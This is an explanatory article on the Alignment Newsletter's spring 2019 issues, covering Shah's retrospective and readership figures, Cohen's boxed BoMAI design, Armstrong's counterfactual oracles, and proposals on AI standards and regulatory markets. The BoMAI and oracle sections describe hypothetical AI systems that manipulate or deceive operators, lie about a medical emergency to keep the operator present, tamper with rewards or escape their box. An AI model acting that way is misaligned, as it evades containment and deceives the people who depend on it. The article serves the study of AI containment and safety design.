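# The Alignment Newsletter in spring 2019: issues #53 to #56 and the one-year retrospective

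## The newsletter and Shah's review of its first year

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Economists study a related problem, the principal-agent problem, in which one person has to get another to act on their behalf. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* considers what economists' models of this problem imply for AI.

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly digest of alignment research. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and wrote most of it himself. It went out by email, and Shah also posted it on Twitter and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the more specialised Alignment Forum. On 10 April 2019 he published a review of the first year, the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*. Issues #53 and #54 followed on 18 and 28 April, and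 #55 and #56 in May.

Shah believed that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, and he estimated the field at 100 to 200 people, including both technical and policy researchers. The newsletter, based on his weekly reading as a graduate student, had become a large part of how those people heard about each other's work.

### How an issue worked

The idea for the newsletter came from a CHAI seminar, where someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job. He circulated issues within CHAI for a little under two months before sending the first public one, on 9 April 2018, to himself and one test recipient. At first he only wanted to tell technical researchers what had come out that week and help them decide whether to read it. Over the year the summaries grew until some could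 be read instead of the paper.

Two other people were writing entries by the time of the review. Richard Ngo had joined in September 2018 and covered a range of topics. Dan Hendrycks joined soon after and covered robustness and uncertainty, roughly the study of how models handle unfamiliar inputs and whether they can detect when they may be wrong. A third writer, Cody Wild, had joined by issue #55.

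Each issue opened with a few highlights, the items Shah most wanted researchers to know about. The rest followed under headings for technical alignment work, then strategy and policy, then other progress in AI, each divided into finer categories. A full entry had a summary of the work and a named writer's opinion of it. Some items got only a link, because Shah had found by the fourth internal issue that he could not summarise everything.

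Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature. Many papers aim to impress, he argued, and even the honest ones come from people who already believe their idea matters, so a researcher who did not do the work can help outsiders judge its importance. (He noticed that this left his own posts without a fresh pair of eyes, and saw no easy fix.)

Shah had decided at the start not to publish strong criticism of any particular piece of research in the newsletter. He expected that about nine times in ten he would think better of a paper after talking to its authors. He also wanted to give space to views he disagreed with, and to avoid alienating people. Harsher remarks went into a private edition for CHAI. He acknowledged that a writer who holds back some of what he believes is more likely to leave a false impression. The nine-in-ten figure is also a guess about his own reactions, and talking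 to an author can soften a critic for reasons unrelated to the paper's merits. Shah may well have been more critical in private of the work that received lukewarm opinions in issues #53 to #56.

Shah saw a large spreadsheet of alignment papers, with their summaries and opinions, as the main product and the weekly email as its changelog. He felt that most readers saw it the other way round. A researcher could filter the spreadsheet by category for a literature review, look up a paper before deciding whether to read it, or search for an idea that had only appeared in blog posts, where Google Scholar is little help. Shah used it a couple of times a week, though he conceded that its categories would make most sense to him because he had invented them. The spreadsheet held little from before 2018. It also had little on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised reasoning agents, because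 Shah often found that work hard to understand.

### Who the readers were

On 5 April 2019 the newsletter had 889 email subscribers. Just over 50% of them typically opened an issue and 10 to 15% clicked a link in it, rates that Shah understood to be very high for a mailing list. In most weeks somewhere between none and 25 people joined. The *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* lists the seven weeks that did better:

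| Between issues | Subscribers | Gain | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 and #2 | 2 to 141 | 139 | First announcement |
| #3 and #4 | 148 to 238 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| #14 and #15 | 328 to 405 | 77 | He no longer knew |
| #16 and #17 | 412 to 524 | 112 | A tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about his favourite newsletters |
| #17 and #18 | 524 to 553 | 29 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's promotion of issue #13 |
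| #18 and #19 | 553 to 590 | 37 | Leftover effect of the previous two weeks |
| #30 and #31 | 653 to 689 | 36 | A blog post by Rosie Campbell about her favourite newsletters |

Of the 887 people who joined during the year, 520 did so in those seven weeks. The last 200 joined over about five months, through word of mouth alone. Shah had done no publicity since the announcement and doubted that he should, because he wrote for people who already knew the basic arguments about AI safety.

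Even if most safety and policy researchers had subscribed, they would make up less than a quarter of the list. To find out who the others were, Shah looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. He had met eight of them and heard of two more. The largest group was six researchers with no publicly visible interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Four subscribers belonged to the community that works on such risks, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, three were interested in AI and existential risk, three were students, and two were involved with AI startups. He could not easily find the other five. For almost anyone he did not already know, he could not work out why they had subscribed.

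If six in 25 is representative, the whole list would include about 210 researchers from outside the field. The sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from roughly 80 to 400, but even 80 would matter, because some of the value Shah claimed for the newsletter depended on such readers.

A commenter on LessWrong tried to explain the size of the list by estimating how many people might want to work on AI risk. The annual survey of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, drew about 2,500 responses, which suggested a movement of around 10,000. About 16% of respondents called AI risk a top priority. If half of those were considering a career in the field, that made about 1,000 people, close to the 889 on the list. Shah found this roughly plausible but said it did not fit his experience, in which perhaps 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the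 field. The estimate multiplies several guesses, so its closeness to 889 is weak evidence.

Shah offered four hypotheses for why outsiders read such a technical newsletter. He thought only the first was plausible, that he had overestimated how hard it was to follow. The others were that people used it only as a list of papers, that it gave them an illusion of understanding, or that they enjoyed feeling part of an elite who could read the jargon. A second-year college student replied that the last hypothesis might apply to them for now, and described slowly building up knowledge by looking up whatever they didn't understand. Other commenters called themselves laymen who skimmed to keep a rough sense of the field. Shah answered that he had not dwelt on such readers because he did not think he was adding much value for them.

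### What it cost and what it was worth

Each issue took 15 to 20 hours to produce, about 15 of them Shah's, though he would have done some of the reading anyway. The newsletter added only four or five hours to his week in the early months, but this rose to eight to ten by the time of the review as his appetite for reading papers fell. Over the year he spent 700 to 800 hours on it, including 300 to 400 that he would otherwise have spent on other things. He said those 300 to 400 hours were about as much time as two of his research projects had taken together, including the papers, blog posts and talks.

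Against this Shah set five sources of benefit:

- Technical researchers learn about parts of the field other than their own.
- Newcomers can build up knowledge without a mentor.
- The wider AI research community sees a good standard of discussion and thinks better of AI safety.
- Shah and CHAI gain a reputation that gives people reason to listen to them later.
- Subscribers outside the field get something from it too.

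Shah knew so little about the last benefit that he counted it as zero. The first had been his purpose from the beginning, and he still expected most of the value to come from it, although it was also the benefit he was least sure existed.

The lack of comments on the newsletter's content troubled Shah. Leaving aside one colleague at CHAI, he received one about every three or four weeks. Perhaps readers treated the newsletter as a list of links and had nothing to discuss, or perhaps what he wrote was sound, since people on the internet are quick to correct mistakes. But if he only told readers things they already believed, he was achieving little. He thought it most likely that he told them things they had not known but agreed with at once, and he suspected that people do not learn much that way either.

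The index of issues on LessWrong, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), supports his account of the facts. Of the first 52 issues, 34 have no comments there, and two issues account for 26 of the 67 comments on the rest. One reader of the review offered a more mundane explanation than any of Shah's, which was that most people read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment on a website, while those who did see it might not care about the particular paper. The reader added that because Shah avoided harsh opinions, little urgently needed correcting. If that is right, the lack of comments reflects the newsletter's format and is weak evidence of whether researchers were learning anything.

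Shah concluded that the newsletter was probably worth the time it took, but he saw a real chance that he would change his mind if he understood its value better. He wrote that reputation alone would not have justified his own hours, even without counting Ngo's and Hendrycks's time. He was persuaded because people in the field kept thanking him, so he thought they must be getting something from it, though he could not say what.

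Readers' thanks are a poor measure of the newsletter's impact, since people who get nothing from a free email rarely write to say so. The comments on the review are a little better. One reader said that without the newsletter they would not know how to find all the new papers and posts, which is the first benefit on Shah's list, but this is only one person's report. The survey Shah ran alongside the review did not settle how much impact the newsletter had, and two years later he was as unsure as before.

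### Information cascades

The only harm Shah thought important enough to discuss was an information cascade. If nearly everyone in a small field reads the same newsletter, they can all pick up a belief from it and then become more confident in it because their colleagues agree, mistaking that agreement for extra evidence.

Shah was not very worried. Each issue contained so much that no single idea was likely to stick with everyone, except perhaps big ideas that the newsletter repeated often. His best example of such an idea was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had voiced it for a year, but the picture was still prevalent among researchers. He would also have been very surprised if an established researcher adopted a whole paradigm just because others believed it, though he acknowledged that researchers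 might give others' belief too much weight.

The example favours him. People who work on AI safety had mostly thought about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments before they subscribed, so it is unsurprising that a newsletter did not change their views. A cascade is much more likely on a narrow question outside the reader's specialty, where the summary may be all they read. Shah came close to making this point in the comments. A reader had argued that the risk was very low because the newsletter clearly separated its writers' opinions from the authors' claims. Shah replied that journalism does this too and people still accept it uncritically, and that his concern was researchers in different areas agreeing too easily. He accepted that the labelling helped and called it his main reason for not worrying much, but said he was not confident that it was enough. The same reader suggested that two contributors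 could write separate opinions on one paper, so that subscribers would see at a glance that informed people disagreed.

Labelling opinions also doesn't help readers account for papers the newsletter left out, and its selection narrowed. By April 2021, Shah was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, which had settled down after a confusing first couple of years. He said this openly, warned readers not to treat inclusion as an evaluation of anyone's work, and told them that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set.

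A reader on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, asked what rules the newsletter should have for hazardous or confidential information. Shah answered that it covered only public documents, so the problem would arise only if someone else published something they should not have and the newsletter then amplified it. He thought this rare enough to leave to his own discretion. The reader was less sure, since the newsletter was becoming a main clearinghouse for alignment research. Shah agreed that it amplified ideas strongly among safety researchers, but he thought that dangerous information does most damage when it spreads outside that group, where the newsletter had much less influence. His own random sample weakens this answer, because most of the people on his list were outside that group.

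### After the review

The newsletter had 1,000 subscribers by issue #54. From that issue on, each title described a main item, while earlier titles had only a number or a date. In #55, Shah announced a podcast in which Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, would read each issue aloud.

Readers of the review also made suggestions. One proposed a separate link post on the Alignment Forum for each important paper, as a place for discussion. Shah doubted that many people besides the proposer would comment but thought it worth trying. Another asked for a yearly or perhaps quarterly overview of which papers had mattered most, and Shah considered writing one every 25 issues. He did not keep to that schedule, but issue #84 covered alignment work from 2018 and 2019. Discussion also picked up for a while. Every issue from #55 to #64 has at least one comment on LessWrong, a run of ten issues,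 compared with a longest run of five before the review.

The growing volume of research was harder to deal with. In April 2019 Shah had considered paying people to write summaries but decided he would rather cover a smaller share of the literature. A reader on the EA Forum thought editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, and Shah replied that this would double its length and people would not read most of it. By summer, though, he was managing only one issue a fortnight, and on 21 August he called for contributors. A month later, in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), CHAI reported that everyone who helped could now choose to be paid, that eight people were writing summaries, and that Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher.

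This got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule and took up less of Shah's time. But by his second review, in April 2021, over half of the nine contributors had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally. Shah did not count this as a failure, because he had come to want a newsletter about his own views, with fewer and longer entries. That was roughly what he had leaned toward originally.

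The second review also gave new figures for the audience. Multiplying the rates by the number of subscribers gives the last row and the third:

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10 to 15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90 to 130 | about 100 |

The number of people opening an issue roughly doubled, while the number who went on to a source stayed about level. In 2019 between a fifth and a third of those who opened an issue clicked a link, and in 2021 about a tenth did. Shah thought this was because his summaries now taught more of the content, leaving less need to read the original, and because each issue had fewer items to click on. The first reason fits what he had been trying to do since 2018. But the data would look the same if many of the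 added readers opened the email and closed it again, a habit he mentioned himself. If readers were relying on the summaries, they were also relying more on one person's reading of the papers, which is when cascades happen.

Growth slowed after that. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Alignment Newsletter* lists over 2,600 subscribers for May 2022, not many more than a year earlier. The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* has no episodes between #171 on 23 January 2022 and #172 on 5 July. In #172, Shah apologised for the long hiatus and wrote that he had been very busy and also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. In 2019 he had promised himself always to continue for at least another three months, because he thought that projects which stop and start with their author's mood do harm. He now intended to resume but would not commit to a weekly schedule.

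Issue #173 appears to have been the last. It covered language models from DeepMind, where Shah had gone to work, and its podcast episode came out on 21 July 2022. Shah's LessWrong index ends with that issue, and MyPodcastData's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* page, which includes chart rankings from November 2025, lists it as the latest episode.

Hendrycks, at least, still helps write a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which reached issue #86 on 24 November 2026. It covers company news, lawsuits and elections and requires no technical background, so it serves the general readers whose interest puzzled Shah in 2019.

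## Issues #54 and #55 on AI systems that should not influence the world

Issues #54 and #55 each pointed readers to an overview of alignment research by Shah himself. In #54 of the Alignment Newsletter it was a two-part interview with Lucas Perry on the AI Alignment Podcast, which first described who was working on what and then went into the details of each approach. In issue #55 it was a video of his talk at the Beneficial AGI conference, where he divided the research into five areas:

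- understanding the future of AI, including what form advanced systems will take
- limiting the influence of an AI system
- robustness, which includes proving that a system meets a specification and deliberately trying to make it fail
- making AI systems helpful, for instance by having them learn what people prefer
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model

He classed boxing and impact measures as work on limiting influence. Boxing means sealing an AI system off from the outside world, and an impact measure is a penalty meant to stop a system from changing the world more than its task requires. The work on helpful systems included iterated amplification and debate. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, a new system learns to imitate the result, and the process repeats. In debate, two AI systems argue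 for different answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner.

The lead item in #54 was also about boxing. A shorter entry in #55 discussed AI systems that change the world just by predicting it.

### How BoMAI works

Reward is the number that training pushes a learning system to make as large as possible. People intend the system to earn it by doing its task, but a capable enough system might get more by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward and stopping anyone from interfering. Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, presented a theoretical design meant to remove that incentive. He called it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic AI. Nobody could build it, because it considers every possible program as an explanation of what it observes. It works like this:

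1. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer. The two exchange text messages, and the operator types in the rewards.
2. Interaction happens in episodes, bounded stretches over which reward adds up, each with a maximum length. BoMAI is myopic, meaning that it chooses actions only for the reward they bring within the current episode.
3. Information can leave the room only through the door. Pressing the button that opens it ends the episode and sets all the remaining rewards to zero.
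4. BoMAI assigns a probability to every program that could serve as its world model, which predicts observations and rewards from its actions. It plans with the single most probable one, searching through all possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest predicted reward.
5. A learning system must sometimes try things whose results it can't yet predict. BoMAI leaves this to a human explorer, who takes over less and less often as there is less to learn.

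Cohen's reason for the last step was that a system that explored out of curiosity would eventually have to try killing everyone to check whether that was a cheat code.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after step 40. The first 40 rewards are already fixed and the other 60 are zero. Nothing the operator does outside, even on BoMAI's advice, can change the total, so BoMAI has no incentive to gain power through the operator.

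Shah found the idea of putting the operator inside the box very interesting. He wrote that in earlier boxing proposals, the person talking to the AI system had been an obvious hole in the box. With the operator inside, the only information that gets out during an episode is that the operator has not yet ended it.

The argument doesn't rule out BoMAI deceiving or manipulating the operator into giving high rewards. The setup also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the post, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI would say no, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. Cohen accepted that BoMAI could only do tasks that the operator can judge without leaving, which for a difficult question means giving an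 answer that sounds right.

Dai also objected to the word "benign" in Cohen's original title, because a false but very persuasive idea could spread after the operator left, even if BoMAI gained nothing by spreading it. Cohen thought such a catastrophe was unlikely to happen by accident, but he changed the word to "unambitious", which means only that BoMAI does not seek power outside.

### A world model that is right for the wrong reason

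All this assumes that BoMAI's world model is accurate. An inaccurate model will lose probability as evidence comes in. The harder case is a model that predicts every reward correctly and still gives BoMAI a reason to affect the outside world.

In an example from Shah's summary, the model simulates the world for a year and then reports what the computer's memory holds as the reward from a year ago. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, that number is what the operator typed in, so the predictions are perfect. But a system planning with this model will look for ways to change the memory. It might persuade the operator to go out and build a second, unboxed AI whose goal is to set that memory cell to its maximum value. The memory model assigns this plan the highest possible reward, even though the correct model assigns it no extra reward.

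If BoMAI carried out the plan, the operator would enter an ordinary reward where the memory model had predicted a perfect one, and BoMAI would then assign that model a lower probability. BoMAI could therefore make this mistake only a limited number of times. But even one unboxed AI might be too many, so Cohen wanted to rule out the memory model before BoMAI acted on it.

Evidence can't distinguish the two models, because they agree until BoMAI acts on the difference. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior, the probability each model has before any evidence. Cohen used a speed prior, which gives a program less probability the more computation it needs. The memory model has to simulate events after the episode to predict a reward within it, so it ought to be slower. But the correct model must also simulate what happens outside between episodes, in order to predict the next one.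 The memory model can run that simulation early, save the result and reuse it, and so be no slower.

The amnesia device was meant to prevent this. At the end of each episode, a truly random draw determines whether the operator receives a drug that makes them forget the episode. An operator who remembers the episode will act differently from one who doesn't, so the draw leads to one of two futures. The memory model has to simulate one of them before the draw, and if it simulates the wrong one, that computation is wasted.

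Suppose, using invented numbers, that simulating the room takes 100 units of computation per episode, that simulating the outside world between episodes takes 50, and that the prior multiplies a model's probability by 0.9 for each unit. Without the device, both models need 150 units. They start out equally probable and predict equally well, so no amount of evidence separates them. With the device, the memory model guesses wrong half the time and has to repeat 50 units of work, which raises its average to 175. Its prior is now 0.9²⁵ (about 0.07) times that of the correct model, so the correct model stays about 14 times as probable however many episodes go by. Since BoMAI plans only with the most probable model, the memory model has no influence.

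The penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the advantage the prior gives simple programs. In this example, the memory model would win if it were simple enough to start with a 20-fold advantage. If each unit multiplied the probability by 0.8 instead of 0.9, the slower memory model would lose a factor of about 260, and the correct model would win despite that advantage.

### The theorem and Shah's reservations

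Under Cohen's theorem, as the number of episodes grows without limit, BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the human explorer would, and its most probable world model eventually gives it no incentive to affect the outside world.

The first version made four assumptions, including that the true model is among those BoMAI considers. Another, the Useless Computation Assumption, was roughly that simulating a future that doesn't happen is at least partly wasted work. A commenter doubted this, since simulating what the operator would do after leaving the room might help predict what the operator does in it. Cohen replied that the work could be somewhat useful, as long as some shorter computation would do the same job. The Natural Prior Assumption was meant to exclude strange programs, such as one that predicts well for a while and then starts serving some other purpose. Cohen expected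 such a program to take longer to describe than one that only predicts.

Shah, who said he was a bit out of his depth with the summary, was generally sceptical of intuitions about what programs can or can't do with extreme amounts of computation, and disputes over BoMAI's assumptions usually depended on such intuitions. He also pointed out that because the theorem is about the limit, it allows arbitrarily bad behaviour early on even if every assumption holds, though the reasoning in the proof might lead people to expect good behaviour from the start.

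The discussion under Cohen's post supports Shah on both points. Cohen had offered prizes for comments and awarded $365 for eight of them. One winner, Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, noticed that the prior penalised programs for running slowly but ignored the computation needed to generate them. A short description could therefore generate a program containing precomputed predictions for a huge number of episodes, which it could look up with almost no computation. Christiano estimated that the speed penalty would have no effect until the number of episodes was far beyond what is physically possible. Cohen, an expert who had worked on the design for months, had not realised how bad the problem was. His mistake was about the kind of question Shah distrusted, and he changed the prior in May 2019.

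Christiano also asked why BoMAI needed the amnesia device. The memory model loses probability every time BoMAI acts on it, so in the limit the mistakes stop with or without the device. Cohen answered that he had wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. Christiano replied that this aim went beyond what the theorem established, and that he wasn't convinced the device achieved it, because many things besides memory could cause similar problems. Christiano's argument was stronger, because a guarantee that escapes will eventually stop is of little use if the first one is irreversible. The case for BoMAI's safety therefore depends on the informal reasoning about its early episodes.

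### The version published in 2020

The design changed a good deal before *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference. The new prior penalises memory instead of time, and the design no longer includes the amnesia device.

A world model now has only ℓ cells of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so every extra cell makes the model less probable. The correct model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update its state afterwards, when memory is not penalized. The memory model has to track the outside world during the episode to predict the reward, so it can no longer avoid the penalty by doing the work in a different order.

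This version assumes, as before, that the true environment and the human explorer's way of acting are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. It also relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that every sufficiently accurate world model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. A world model is benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused.

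Cohen and colleagues proved from these assumptions that, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the human's. The safety result is slightly weaker. For any probability below 1, a small enough β ensures, with at least that probability, that BoMAI's chosen world model is benign in every episode after some point. The theorem does not establish when that point comes.

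They also tested a loose form of the new assumption, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. For each of ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments for learning systems, they took the smallest neural network among the better-than-average entries on a public leaderboard. They measured memory roughly, by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables describing it. Width tended to rise with size, from 20 for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24.

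This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues didn't claim to settle the question. The last two tasks have the same number of variables but differ fourfold in width. Entrants had no particular reason to make their networks as small as possible, and the networks had learned to choose actions rather than simulate an environment. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues had found no such data.

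Shah's reservation about early behaviour still applies. Their answer, which they called hand-waving, is that BoMAI will quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. That is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge, but it does not carry over to today's language models, which learn a great deal about the world from text before anyone gives them a task.

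The journal version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, kept the memory-based prior and still offered only a result about the limit. It described BoMAI as "not remotely tractable", while expressing the hope that practical systems could borrow its safety features. Cohen has since worked on other approaches. ML Anthology lists a 2025 paper that he wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

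### Self-confirming predictions

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. This restriction is meant to limit its influence, but its answers still affect what people do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned that most oracles would have an incentive to gain control by manipulating their users through those answers.

Issue #55 summarised two posts by Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on how this could happen to an oracle whose only goal is accuracy. BoMAI avoids the problem because the operator enters every reward before anything leaves the room. But no one can score an oracle's forecast of outside events until the outcome is known, and by then people may have read the forecast and reacted.

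Shah's summary mentions an oracle that predicts zero profit for a company. For example, with invented numbers, if the oracle predicts a profit of £1 million, the owners carry on as usual and the company earns £1 million. If it predicts zero, the owners assume something is about to go badly wrong, close the company and earn nothing. Both predictions come true. A prediction of £500,000 does not, because the owners cut back and earn only £300,000. Training for accuracy will steer the oracle away from £500,000, but it does not favour £1 million over zero.

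It may even favour zero. Suppose the company is equally likely to earn £900,000 or £1.1 million if it stays open. A forecast of £1 million will be wrong by £100,000 either way, while a forecast of zero will be exactly right. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the more general danger that an oracle judged on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

In other cases no accurate prediction exists. If someone has decided to say something different from whatever the oracle predicts, every prediction that person hears will be wrong.

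The problem as Shah described it requires a world model good enough to represent the effects of the oracle's own predictions. A cruder system could perhaps learn to make self-fulfilling predictions by trial and error, if its training kept rewarding forecasts that came true because people had read them.

Armstrong's solution is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. One way to train it is to erase some forecasts at random before anyone sees them and score the oracle only on those. The owners carry on as usual when a forecast is erased, so a forecast of zero would miss by about £1 million, and £1 million is now the best answer. The oracle has no information about which forecasts will be erased, so it gives the same answer when the owners do read the forecast.

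Christiano had asked whether such an oracle needed a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it did not, and that a system that simply learns to predict the next observation in a series could serve as the oracle. The owners could also ask for an ordinary prediction and compare it with the oracle's. A large gap would show that the forecast itself could greatly change the outcome.

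This safety measure slows training because the oracle learns only from erased forecasts. If the system erases one in 100, it takes about 100 forecasts to get one training example. Erasing more of them gives the oracle more to learn from, but people more often have to do without a forecast they may badly need.

The predictions also describe a world in which nobody has read them. Suppose a faulty product is going to cost the company £2 million. The oracle predicts the loss, the owners withdraw the product, and the loss never happens. The warning was valuable, but the owners can't learn from it what they will earn after withdrawing the product. For that they would need a prediction that takes their reaction into account, which brings back the original problem.

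Erasing one oracle's forecast also leaves other oracles' forecasts in place. If a bank and an investor each use an oracle to predict the same company's profit, the bank's forecast can still affect the company when the investor's has been erased. Each oracle can then learn from outcomes that the other has influenced, and the two may still end up with a self-confirming prediction. To prevent this, the bank and the investor would have to erase their forecasts at the same time. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates Armstrong's design in ordinary machine learning terms and lists further problems with oracles that the design does not solve.

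## Issue #55 on standards, private regulators and company ethics boards

Most safety measures depend on many competing companies adopting them, but a company that takes time over safety may fall behind one that doesn't. The two highlights of issue #55 were proposals for dealing with this problem, one through international standards and the other through private regulators.

### Cihon's case for international standards

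In *Standards for AI Governance*, a report for Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, Cihon (2019) urged AI researchers to help write international standards. He adopted a broad definition of a standard, "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". A standard can describe a product, such as the dimensions of a shipping container, or a process, such as how a company protects its data. Popular software can become a standard without a committee's approval, as Google's machine learning toolkit TensorFlow did.

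Cihon also sorted standards by why organisations follow them. Phone makers readily adopt a common standard because a phone is more useful when it can call every other phone. He called these network standards. A factory has no such reason to follow a pollution standard, because it pays for the cleaner process while most of the benefit goes to other people. Pollution therefore requires an enforced standard, which organisations follow because someone checks or certifies compliance.

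One of his examples was ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet by 2017 organisations in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates, partly to improve their reputation with environmental regulators. So companies will pay a lot to meet an enforced standard. It is less clear how much the standard reduces pollution, and Cihon acknowledged that it had not solved the larger environmental problems.

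Cihon preferred international standards because countries may compete for AI companies by regulating them less, a race to the bottom. This pressure can work even if no company moves abroad or threatens to. He conceded in a footnote that researchers seldom observe such races, since laws and investments change slowly. He expected the stakes in AI to overcome that inertia, but this was a guess, and much of his case for international standards depends on it.

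ISO standards are voluntary, but governments and companies help to spread them. When members of the World Trade Organization regulate a product, they must use the international standard if a suitable one exists. A multinational that has to comply in one large market may find it cheaper to comply everywhere, and then lobby other countries to hold its competitors to the same rule. DuPont did this after the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the trade rule doesn't cover basic research, and few disputes under it have ended successfully. Cihon accepted that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

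A company or group can develop a standard for its own use and then submit it to ISO for approval as an international standard. The programming language C, from Bell Laboratories, and the PDF format, from Adobe, both began this way. Microsoft won approval for its Open XML document format after placing its own experts on several national committees. Cihon suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by leading AI companies, could apply for the right to put specifications to a vote of ISO's national members. More than a hundred standards had passed that way.

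Cihon thought such cases should encourage researchers, who could have more influence by joining a standards committee than by advising a legislature. But Microsoft's success also shows how a company can shape the rules it will have to follow. At the time, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee that contributed to ISO's work on AI.

He expected standards to change research culture too. An organisation that adopts a standard commits to its aims and accepts that outsiders have a stake in the organisation's work. Its researchers repeat the required steps until they become routine. Software can also prompt them, for instance by requiring them to complete a checklist on risks and precautions before they train a model.

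Shah guessed that network standards such as TensorFlow were the most influential. But people benefit from them mainly because everyone uses the same one, so he doubted that they could change culture in ways unrelated to efficiency. The report convinced him that enforced standards also matter, because organisations often comply to get a certificate that makes consumers trust them.

Cihon's checklist partly answers Shah's doubt, because researchers might accept a short safety check as part of a toolkit they want anyway, at least until a rival toolkit leaves it out. Shah's point about consumer trust applies to products such as self-driving cars, whose buyers may look for a safety certificate, but not to a system that becomes dangerous during training, before it has any buyers.

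### How a regulatory market works

The other highlight was a proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Shah summarised an early version, and Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, later set it out in full. They argued that governments are too slow and short of expertise to regulate AI in detail, while companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. In a regulatory market, private regulators do the detailed work and the government supervises them. For self-driving cars, it would go like this:

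1. The government sets a measurable goal, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several competing private regulators, each of which must show that its methods can achieve the goal.
3. Every self-driving car company must buy regulation from one of them. It can choose which one, and it can switch.
4. The regulator decides what its customers must do. One might make them train their vision systems on images designed to fool them. Another might collect data from the cars and use machine learning to detect risky driving.
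5. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's customers and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that misses the goal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the limit is one serious accident per million miles and that a regulator's customers drive 50 million miles a year. At that rate, they would have about 50 accidents a year. If they have 80, the regulator is almost certainly failing, because chance would rarely push the number above 65 or so. The government can tell this without understanding how the regulator tests cars.

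Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but not by offering weaker safety, because they would all have to meet the same goal. Clark and Hadfield hoped that profits would attract engineers and investors to the work, and that safety researchers would leave AI companies to found regulators. Shah especially liked the idea of regulators growing out of researchers' own concerns, though he wasn't sure how likely it was. He thought the proposal closely resembled an enforced standard, except that only the goal would have to be the same for everyone.

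### Capture and weak competition

A private regulator earns its money from the companies it regulates, so it may help them cheat to keep their business. This is a form of regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Clark and Hadfield relied on the government to prevent it by checking results and revoking licences. They thought this would be easier than regulating the industry directly, because officials might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Rival regulators would also have a reason to report cheating.

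Their own example of credit rating agencies shows how badly this can go. American financial rules came to depend on the ratings of a few private agencies, and from the 1970s the agencies charged the organisations whose bonds they rated. They gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. The government had barely supervised them and had shielded them from lawsuits. It had approved ten agencies by the time Clark and Hadfield wrote, but two dominated the market. So many rules relied on their ratings that a threat to withdraw approval was hard to believe. Competition didn't necessarily help either. After errors had damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's issued more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

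Competition also needs enough customers. Clark and Hadfield warned that if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, they can hardly support several regulators. The government could cap each regulator's market share and make switching easier, but it can't create more AI developers. If six developers were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two customers and would find it hard to be strict, because losing one would cost it about half its income.

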